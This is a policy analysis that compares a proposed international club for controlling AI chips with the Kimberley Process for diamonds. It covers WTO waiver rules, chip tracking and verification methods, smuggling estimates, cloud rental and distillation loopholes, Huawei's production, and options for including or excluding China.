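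A ruling would do China little good while the WTO's Appellate Body cannot function. The United States blocked new appointments, and the last member's term ended in 2020. MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026) reported that the body still could not hear appeals. A panel ruling does not take effect while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can stop the case indefinitely by appealing, as the United States did with the steel rulings in January 2023.

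WTO members missed their 2024 deadline to restore a fully working dispute system. Some use an interim appeal arrangement, which includes China, the EU and Japan but not the United States. China could therefore obtain a final ruling against the EU over Dutch chip-making machines, or against Japan, but not against the United States over a similar restriction. Countries in the arrangement would face more legal risk in a chip club than the United States would, and might hesitate to join without a waiver.

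The underlying rules still matter even though the appeals system is broken. A panel can still find that a government has violated them, which may embarrass it and help its opponents justify retaliation. Countries also continue to bring cases, with 13 started in 2025, three more than the year before.

### Could a waiver pass if China opposed it?

Legally, China could not veto a waiver alone, because the agreement that created the WTO lets three-fourths of its members grant one. The only other substantive requirement is that there be "exceptional circumstances", which has never been hard to meet. But in 1995 members agreed to seek consensus first and to vote only if that failed. From then until at least 2008, according to Feichtner, they made every decision on waivers by consensus.

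A vote would be difficult to win. The WTO had 166 members in 2025, so supporters would need 125 votes and could lose if 42 members opposed them or stayed away. The EU would supply 27 votes, one per member state. Many of the rest would have to come from countries that make no advanced chips and might fail the club's test. These countries would have little reason to support a rule that could be used against them unless the club offered something in return, such as help with inspections and a reliable way to buy chips once they were certified.

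Many members might also refuse to break the custom of deciding by consensus, even if they liked the club. A government that helps outvote China over chips could later be outvoted on a matter it cares about more. Pauwelyn's alternative, an official interpretation of the security exception, has the same problem because it also needs the approval of three-fourths of the members.

The diamond waiver faced no opposition of this kind. Any country could apply to join the KP, most of the important diamond countries already had, and no great power stood to lose its supply of diamonds. China let the waiver's extensions pass as a member of the KP, but it would not have that reason to support a waiver for a chip club designed to exclude it.

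If China belonged to the chip club, a waiver would be much easier to obtain, and China would have accepted the restrictions it faced. If China were not a member, the club would have to operate without a waiver, defend its general rules under Article XX, and justify its restrictions on China under the security exception.

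## Would AI chips be easier to police than diamonds?

AI chips would be easier than rough diamonds to follow from maker to buyer, because a handful of companies make them and each chip can carry a unique identifier. But a customer can rent AI chips in another country over the internet, whereas cutting or selling a diamond requires having it. A developer can also copy some of what a model has learned without using the chips that trained it.

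### Few factories, many diggers

The Kimberley Process (KP) is weakest where very large numbers of people dig for diamonds by hand and sell to buyers who may keep no records. But advanced AI chips come from very few factories. Ansari lists only three companies making leading-edge chips as of 2023: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Even including previous generations of chips, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make them. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, on machines that only ASML supplies. Chip design is also concentrated, and Nvidia is the leading company. Governments could therefore record every new AI chip before its first sale, which no KP participant can do for hand-dug stones.

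Diamonds and AI chips differ in other ways that affect a certificate. The table uses a diamond price of $100 a carat, close to the average India paid in 2025.

| Property | Rough diamonds | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of each item | No agreed test of where a stone came from | Serial number and, on some chips, a secret key set at manufacture |
| Quantity worth $500,000 | About one kilogram | 16 Nvidia H100s |
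| Useful life | Unlimited | A few years |
| Mixing | Dealers mix stones from several countries | Customers share the chips in a data centre |
| Use without possession | None | Renting chips or copying a model |

A kilogram of diamonds fits in a small bag, while sixteen H100s usually fill two servers that together weigh well over 100 kilograms. People do smuggle chips in small numbers, but training a large model requires thousands of them in a building with a large power supply. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, although power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation. Such evidence helps only if the government where the building stands wants to find it, or if other governments are willing to act on what they see.

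Because chips go out of date, a company that relies on smuggled ones also has to keep finding replacements.

Mixing chips damages the records less than mixing diamonds does, because a chip keeps its serial number in any server. Policing becomes harder later, when a data centre divides the same machines among many customers.

### How to certify a chip

A registry would give each chip an identity at the factory, and owners would report every sale, move and disposal. Anyone can copy a printed number, so engineers are studying how to identify chips by tiny differences from manufacturing. A registry also depends on owners reporting honestly, unless somebody checks their reports against the chips.

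One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip, which signs it with its secret key and sends it back. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore, because even light could travel no farther than that and back in the time. A slow network can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer, and replies to several servers narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

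The same kind of key lets a chip sign reports about itself. Nvidia's H100 can produce a signed report that its basic software is genuine, a feature meant to protect customers' data in shared data centres. A chip club would want to know much more, such as how much computing went into a model. The H100 has counters that record its calculations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Secure counters exist only as designs. One design would spread 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, using less than 1 per cent of its area.

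Inspectors can also visit a data centre, count the chips and compare them with the registry. This requires no new technology, but it takes a lot of labour and shows only what is there on the day of the visit. The strictest inspections, which would combine visits at short notice, laboratory tests that destroy sample chips, and continuous monitoring, are not yet practical.

The table gives Ansari's ratings from April 2026 for the main options.

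| Method | What it could do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Trade records | Reveal unusual flows of chips through a country | Usable now |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Show who rented how many chips | Usable now |
| Inspection of data centres | Confirm that chips are where owners say | Usable now |
| Chip registry | Record who should have each chip | Near term |
| Location check by software | Show roughly where a chip is | Near term |
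| Secure counter on the chip | Show how much computing a chip has done | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Show how a developer trained a model | Needs research |
| Off-switch in the chip | Stop a chip whose licence has expired | Needs research |
| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | Stop one government from acting alone | Speculative |

Most of the methods that are ready or nearly ready deal with where chips are and who has them, as KP certificates try to do for diamonds. Most methods for revealing what people do with the chips still need research.

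This hardware does not have to be tamper-proof. A well-equipped state laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but Ansari thinks doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical. The greater danger is a hidden flaw introduced during design or production, because it would affect every chip in the batch. Ansari recommends hardware that shows when it has been tampered with, so inspectors can detect cheating afterwards, as nuclear inspectors do.

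### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring some of these checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to detect when advanced chips sent abroad are diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, gives the vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote.

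By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put the bill into the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The bill was not yet law as of 5 December.

Its effect would depend on which method the Commerce Department chose. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three options: inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips. Company statements would have the same weakness as the declarations that European diamond importers sign, because a dishonest supplier can mislead an honest importer.

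Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objected that the committee's text allows "periodic" audits without requiring surprise visits, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors came. KP review visits have the same fault. Rehman also objected that the department would have up to a year after the act passed to impose the requirement.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, the largest chip designer, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately they could do it. Nvidia did not respond to reporters' requests for confirmation. On 30 November the company announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence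 software, which can track processors for US government audits. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

### How many chips leak out

The fullest public estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's.

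Epoch AI's researchers estimated the quantity in two ways. First, they added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undiscovered cases gave a median of 530,000. Second, they estimated how many sellers were active in China's grey market and how much each sold, which gave 700,000. The final figure combines the two estimates.

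The result depends heavily on how much smuggling remains hidden. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists detect between 10 and 80 per cent of it, with a median of 25 per cent. It based this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected as often.

Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI estimated 169,000 for that year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI based much of its market estimate on the CNAS method.

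Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In the larger one, American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. In the indictment, they explicitly alleged that $510 million worth had reached China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found equipment containing only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI.

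The gap at Megaspeed is similar to the one that exposed the Republic of Congo, where diamond exports far exceeded production. Counting chips is more precise than estimating what diggers could find, but the count does not show where the missing 50,000 went. The Department of Justice (2026) confirmed in November that it was leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed but did not announce charges. Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025, a month after American investigators asked for its sales records.

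The department also said that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. In *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, Faisal (2026) counted 11 people charged in four cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026, only two of whom had pleaded guilty so far. In all four cases, suppliers had sold the chips legally before they were diverted, so concentrated production did not prevent the diversion. A registry that tracked later owners might have exposed it sooner.

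Penalties can be large. Fortune (2026) reported nearly $420 million in fines and forfeitures over 12 months for smuggling semiconductor technology to China. But $252 million of this came from a single case about chip-making equipment, so the total is weak evidence of the risk facing someone who smuggles finished chips.

Smuggling chips into China is easier in one way than smuggling diamonds into a Kimberley Process country. Customs officers in Antwerp have to refuse rough stones without a certificate, but Epoch AI notes that selling chips under US export controls is not illegal inside China. Only the exporting side enforces the controls. If China belonged to the club and cooperated, officials at both ends could compare their records.

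### Renting a chip in another country

A Chinese company can rent AI chips abroad instead of smuggling them in. It can send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result. The chips stay in Malaysia, so KP officials, who inspect goods at a border, would have nothing to examine.

In 2009 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised that its export controls did not cover selling computing power through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. A company could therefore legally rent chips that American exporters were barred from shipping to it.

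A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round its restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule therefore covers a Chinese-owned subsidiary in Singapore as well as a company based in Shanghai.

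"Significant" means more than 12 million units of a measure called total processing performance, in one data centre or several linked ones. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. Running at half their top speed, 760 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ calculations in about a month. Trager and colleagues would require a licence for training runs starting at that size, and Scher and colleagues would ban them. A customer might also rent from several unconnected companies and stay below the limit at each. The rule targets very large projects and allows smaller ones that some designs for a chip club would restrict.

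Data centres that already sold this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat works because chips age, and a data centre that can't get new ones will gradually lose its customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where American officials see a risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt.

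The defence act may add to these limits. One of the other chip bills attached to it, the AI Overwatch Act, also deals with Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

A chip club could write a similar rule into its members' laws, but it would need to know who the real customers were. KP officials have never needed to know who ends up with a diamond. Ansari suggests checks like those banks make on new clients, and thinks cloud companies could introduce them fairly soon. A customer refused by one company could still go to another, so the companies would have to share information about their clients.

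### Copying what a model has learned

An outsider can also benefit from advanced chips through the models trained on them. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model can gain some of the first one's abilities with much less computing power. An ordinary paid account may be enough, so the outsider doesn't have to obtain advanced chips or rent a data centre that has them.

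Distillation also weakens limits on training inside the club. A developer could train one very large model under licence, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller model that falls below the limit. Ansari describes this as a known gap in rules based on the amount of computing.

In October 2026 members of both parties in Congress proposed that the US standards agency, NIST, write guidance on countering distillation by foreign companies. One sponsor said it was "incredibly expensive" for American AI companies to stay ahead and that distillation rewarded stealing over innovation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Guidance may help companies recognise suspicious accounts, but honest customers also ask models thousands of questions.

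Open weights are even easier to obtain. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and a developer who publishes them lets anyone download the model and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot then recall the copies or fix a fault in all of them. Users can also retrain the model for a new purpose, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing power used in the original training. Certificates cannot track the weights, because a copy need not include any record of where it came from.

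American policy on model weights has moved in the opposite direction from policy on rented chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of some unpublished weights, and the November 2026 rule formally removed that category. Researchers and countries with few chips benefit from published weights, so many governments would resist a club that tried to ban publication.

Distillation and open weights don't remove the need for chips. A developer still needs them to train a distilled copy, and a company serving millions of users needs many to run the model. An excluded country could obtain a capable model either way but still lack the computing power to develop the next one or use the current one on a large scale.

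### Better evidence, more ways round it

A club for AI chips would avoid the KP's worst problem, which is that an honest export official may have no way to find out where a stone came from. It would also depend less on each government's word, because a signed location signal from a chip could contradict a false statement by a government or a data centre.

But members would then have to trust whoever controlled the keys and the tracking software, which today would largely mean American companies under American law. Many states would object even more strongly to an off-switch, because a trade dispute could suddenly cost them computing power. No KP participant can remotely make another's diamonds worthless.

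Some of the KP's weaknesses would remain. Smugglers would still use countries with loose controls, and a government that profited from the trade could still ignore smuggling.

A chip club would have a better chance of stopping outsiders from amassing very large numbers of new chips than of stopping them from getting capable AI. Members could limit outsiders' chips with a registry, location checks and control of rented access, most of which they could set up soon. Keeping capable AI from outsiders would require controlling information that people can easily copy.

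Even the first aim has a time limit. Ansari suggests that between about 2032 and 2036, chip-making could become dispersed enough to undermine hardware controls. Even if work on secure counters and similar devices began in earnest in 2026, they might not be in wide use until 2032 or later.

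## Could a chip club shut out China?

A chip club could probably keep most advanced foreign chips out of China for several years, because China cannot yet make nearly enough of its own. Getting China to accept the club's rules would be much harder. The Chinese government has already kept its companies from buying large numbers of available American chips, so the threat of losing access to them may not persuade it.

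### Losing a supplier instead of a customer

The Kimberley Process (KP) punishes outsiders by taking away their customers, which a mining country cannot easily replace. A chip club would take away suppliers instead, and a buyer with enough money and engineers can try to make its own chips. If a Chinese company cannot buy from Nvidia, it may buy from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, which can use the money to develop better ones.

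A ban on buying an outsider's diamonds can hurt as much after ten years as it did at first, but a ban on selling it chips would lose force if its own factories caught up. Those factories could then supply other excluded countries. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported in September that Huawei was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. But Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has said the company is far from meeting demand at home and has no plans yet for a general expansion abroad, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026).

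Excluding a buyer also costs the seller revenue. So far Nvidia has found plenty of other customers. Huxiu reported that Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was $96.2 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. Nvidia forecast $108 billion for the next quarter without counting on any data-centre sales in China. If demand elsewhere weakened, the company would have more reason to lobby against the ban.

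### When would an outsider join?

A simple model shows what the club's threat depends on. Let B be the value to an outsider of the compute it could import as a member. Let h be the share of that value it can replace without joining, using its own chips, smuggled chips and rented ones. Let G be what it gains by staying outside the rules, for example by training models that the club forbids. Exclusion then costs the outsider B(1 − h), and it joins only if

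B(1 − h) > G.

The numbers below are purely illustrative, with B = 100 and G = 40.

| Share replaced (h) | Cost of exclusion | Gain from staying outside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70 | 40 | Joins |
| 0.6 | 40 | 40 | Indifferent |
| 0.65 | 35 | 40 | Stays out |

At h = 0.3, the threat works by a comfortable margin. At h = 0.65, the outsider still loses a third of the value of its imports, but would rather accept that loss than obey the rules. If the ban led it to build factories that raised h from 0.3 by 0.05 a year, the threat would stop working after six years.

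A rising h does not always make the club fail, because B can rise too. If foreign chips improved so much that B doubled to 200, an excluded outsider with h = 0.65 would again lose 70. But more powerful AI might also raise G, the value of freedom from the rules. If G doubled as well, the outsider would still stay out. If G is larger than B, the outsider will not join even if it can replace none of the foreign chips.

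The outsider must also believe that joining will get it the chips. Suppose it sees only a 50 per cent chance that members will keep supplying it after it accepts the rules. At h = 0.3, the expected benefit of joining then falls from 70 to 35, which is less than G. With these numbers, the outsider would join only if it were at least 57 per cent confident that members would keep supplying it.

### Lessons from climate clubs

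*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) studies a similar problem, in which a country that cuts its carbon emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else. In Nordhaus's basic model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a ton of emissions, multiplied by its own share of world output. With ten equal countries, each would set a tenth of the price that would be best for all of them together.

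A state that trains a dangerous AI model is in a similar position, since it keeps the profits and any military advantage while other countries share the harm from an accident. This is one reason G may be large.

Nordhaus proposed that members agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a ton, and put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. He found that without penalties, the only stable coalitions made minimal emissions cuts. A fairly low tariff was enough to bring most countries in, as long as the agreed price was no higher than about $50 a ton.

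One of his conditions for a successful club is that members can exclude or penalise outsiders without much harm to themselves. A chip club meets this condition as long as Nvidia can sell its chips elsewhere, though Chinese retaliation could change that.

The comparison with a climate club is weaker on the purpose of the penalty. A climate club wants every country to join, because each new member cuts its emissions. Some supporters of chip controls would not want China to have the chips even if it met every safety rule, because they value America's lead in compute for its own sake. China has no reason to change its conduct if that would not end the ban.

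### How much can Chinese chips replace?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It estimates Nvidia's output at the equivalent of 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power.

To turn this into a value for h, one has to guess how many chips Chinese companies would buy if they could. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China, including chips made there. If Chinese companies with free access would buy a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, Huawei's production would replace 38 per cent of those purchases, or 19 per cent if they would buy a fifth. Huawei's contribution to h is therefore very roughly 0.2 to 0.4, before counting other Chinese chipmakers, smuggling or rented chips.

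China's chips are also weaker. Huawei's best, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The gap is smaller for work that depends heavily on memory speed, such as generating answers with a trained model. If an Ascend 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's current B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two offer the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei also connects up to 384 chips in one system to make up for the weakness of each.

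Over the next two years, h seems more likely to fall than rise. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor very quickly, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's chips in 2026 rely on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled in, and that the stockpile will run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. On the same guesses as before, that would replace only 5 to 10 per cent of what Chinese companies might otherwise import.

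The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar conclusion using assumptions generous to Huawei. Even if Huawei made four million AI chips in 2027, they would supply about 2 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

Smuggled memory could change this. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. That is an extreme case, but it would replace more than half, and perhaps all, of the imports China had lost. A club would therefore need to control memory and chip-making machines as well as finished AI chips. South Korea would be an essential member, because Samsung and SK Hynix make high-bandwidth memory there.

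Market share can be a misleading measure of China's independence. Xu said Huawei's own data showed that its Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in China, but he gave no numbers. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, published by Tom's Hardware, reported a similar forecast by analysts. A company can easily lead a market that its main rival can hardly enter, even if customers cannot get the chips they need. Huxiu reported that quoted prices for the Ascend 950DT rose by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, mainly because memory became more expensive.

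Chinese customers are nonetheless becoming less tied to Nvidia. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has published software that lets developers write code for both Nvidia and Huawei chips through the same interface. Once a company has rebuilt its data centres around Huawei's chips, access to Nvidia's is worth less to it. A long exclusion could therefore lower B permanently, even if h stays small.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei's main hope of catching up after that is to stack layers of circuits, and the first Ascend chip built this way is due in 2030. Nvidia should be selling stacked chips two years earlier.

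### The H200s that China did not take

In January 2026 the US government began considering exports of the H200 chip to Chinese companies case by case, subject to the 25 per cent tariff. It approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But in July a US official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

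Nvidia's sales of the licensed chips to China then grew to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). But on 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

The Chinese government had been restricting imports of the H200 to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. AsiaOne, citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but calculates about as fast, so these chips would have about two-thirds of the computing power of everything Huawei will make in 2026. The number is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, which would pay for 600,000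 chips only at $4,000 each. Most of them may not have been sold yet, or the count may be too high.

Even a much smaller stockpile would matter for the model. Chinese companies feel the chip shortage, but the government decides whether China joins a club. If officials care more about building up Huawei than about giving Alibaba the best chips this year, the relevant B is lower than the companies' demand suggests.

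The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that China will create demand for its own chipmakers whatever the United States does, so American sales would do little to slow them. The H200 episode supports this. China promotes its own chips even when it can import, which weakens the argument that exclusion is what drives it to make them. Exclusion is also a weaker bargaining tool against a government that limits its own imports, because that government has less to fear from a ban.

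### Rented chips and the gap between models

Chinese developers seem to depend heavily on chips they rent abroad. Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power, according to anonymous sources quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would fall another six months behind every year. It could partly make up for this by putting more improvements into each release.

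Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed its November target for a new flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The new US limits on rented chips could delay the launch until 2027. But in November Z.AI released an improved version of a smaller model, which it says performs as well as models three to four times its size.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Researchers disagree about whether it is growing. CAISI, an American government testing centre, judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*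 found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". A lag of several months can look small in test scores if the leading models all do well.

About 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, seven times China's share, yet China's models are only months behind. Distillation and more efficient training probably explain much of why the gap is so small. So h is higher for a government that mainly wants a single very capable model than for a government that wants enough chips to run such models across its whole economy. Chatham House expects the second aim to become more important, because countries will compete over how widely and effectively they use AI as well as over who has the best model.

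### How China could respond

China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and many kinds of electronics. In 2025 it began requiring export licences for several of them. It announced much wider controls that October, then suspended them as part of a truce with the United States. If excluded, China could bring such controls back and aim them at the club's members. None of the countries the KP has excluded could threaten its members this way.

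If China retaliated, excluding it would do more harm to members, especially small ones whose factories need Chinese materials. Retaliating would also be risky for China. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply, so a wider trade war over chips could hurt China more.

Chinese officials have objected in general terms to closed clubs. The government's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' development of AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation and warned against letting a few countries and companies monopolise the technology. China might therefore answer a Western chip club with an organisation of its own, although it has few advanced chips to offer members.

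Luo Xia, a Chinese business writer, argues in a Huxiu article that American controls have made it harder for China to develop AI but have given its companies more reason to pay for independence.

China might still accept some common rules. It was among more than 20 countries, including the United States, that acknowledged the dangers of advanced AI at a summit in Britain in 2023. A year later, Wasil and colleagues saw early signs of Chinese interest in international governance, but wrote that it was too soon to tell how China would respond to particular proposals.

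### Keep China out

The Council on Foreign Relations and the Institute for Progress both favour restricting chip sales to China. They argue that Huawei cannot fill the gap because American and allied controls deny Chinese factories the best chip-making machines. The Institute for Progress considers withholding powerful chips the best way to maximise America's lead in compute in the short term.

China would probably find it harder to get around a chip club than Russia has found it to get around the G7 diamond ban. Russia had other buyers and still exports almost as many diamonds as before, but China has no foreign supplier that could replace Nvidia and TSMC. Third countries also have less reason to help China, because a data centre in Malaysia, for example, needs new American chips to stay in business. The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia have been looking for American customers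 instead since the United States restricted large-scale rentals to Chinese companies.

If China were excluded, it also could not veto the club's decisions the way Russia vetoes decisions in the KP, but it would have no duty to follow them. Having fewer chips might delay a Chinese laboratory in building a dangerous model, but would not require it to build the model more safely. Based on the record so far, the delay might be well under a year. Members could use that time to improve their own safeguards or to race ahead.

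Chatham House thinks controls on chips alone will largely fail, because developers adapt to shortages and smugglers get round them. It wants the United States and its partners to add limits on large training runs, cloud access and the use of finished models. These limits would make exclusion harder to evade, but would still leave Chinese developers outside the rules.

### Let China in on the same terms

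Scher and colleagues instead drafted a treaty that puts the United States and China jointly in charge, because a ban on building superintelligence would fail if either country ignored it. That reasoning applies less to ordinary safety rules, which could prevent some accidents even if one large country stayed out.

Russia's conduct inside the KP is the main argument against this approach. A chip club would need to update its limits often, and China or the United States could make the rules useless just by vetoing every revision.

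Arms control offers a closer precedent for an agreement between two rivals. It shows that rivals can inspect each other for years, but that a dispute over something else can end the inspections. Under the first START treaty, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors visited each other's nuclear sites, and some monitored missile factories around the clock. New START also relied on inspections and on decisions by consensus. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both sides said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but Wasil and colleagues note that this was harder to confirm without inspections.

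A club could admit China without giving it a veto. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology, which gives them influence but not individual control. But China would have less reason to join a body that could outvote it. In the model, a veto makes the rules less burdensome for China to obey, because it could stop members from tightening them. A veto would therefore make China more willing to join, but it would also weaken the club.

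Admission on equal terms also means selling China advanced chips once it qualifies. Few American politicians seem ready for that. In December 2026 Congress was moving to ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China.

### Start small and leave the door open

Trager and colleagues suggest a small group of states could start a club and expand it later, while talks on a global agreement continue. They think a small start may be the only way to reach an agreement soon. It could also help the wider talks, because governments that held out for better terms would know the others could go ahead without them.

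A small club of suppliers could avoid some of the trouble that Russia caused as both an insider and an outsider. If it included the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, it would control most of the equipment, memory and processors that an outsider needs. It could also settle its voting rules before China joined. Russia helped negotiate the KP as a founder, so the other governments never had the chance to offer it membership without a veto.

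Open membership might not be enough to make the club grow. Nordhaus found that coalitions tend to stay very small unless they penalize non-members, with only two or three members in the simplest version of his model. The trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues propose would be such a penalty. Whether they were severe enough to persuade China to join would depend on G, which nobody outside the Chinese government can measure. If Chinese leaders see unrestricted AI as essential to their military security, G may outweigh the value of any supply of chips.

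The club can do more about China's doubts. It could publish the test for membership, let inspectors from several countries apply it, and promise a certified state a fixed quantity of chips for a fixed number of years. Wasil and colleagues note that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies both encourage countries to take part by supporting peaceful uses of the technology. After the American policy reversals of 2025 and 2026, a Chinese official would have good reason to doubt an American promise of chips in return for inspections. The promise would be more believable if several supplying governments made it.
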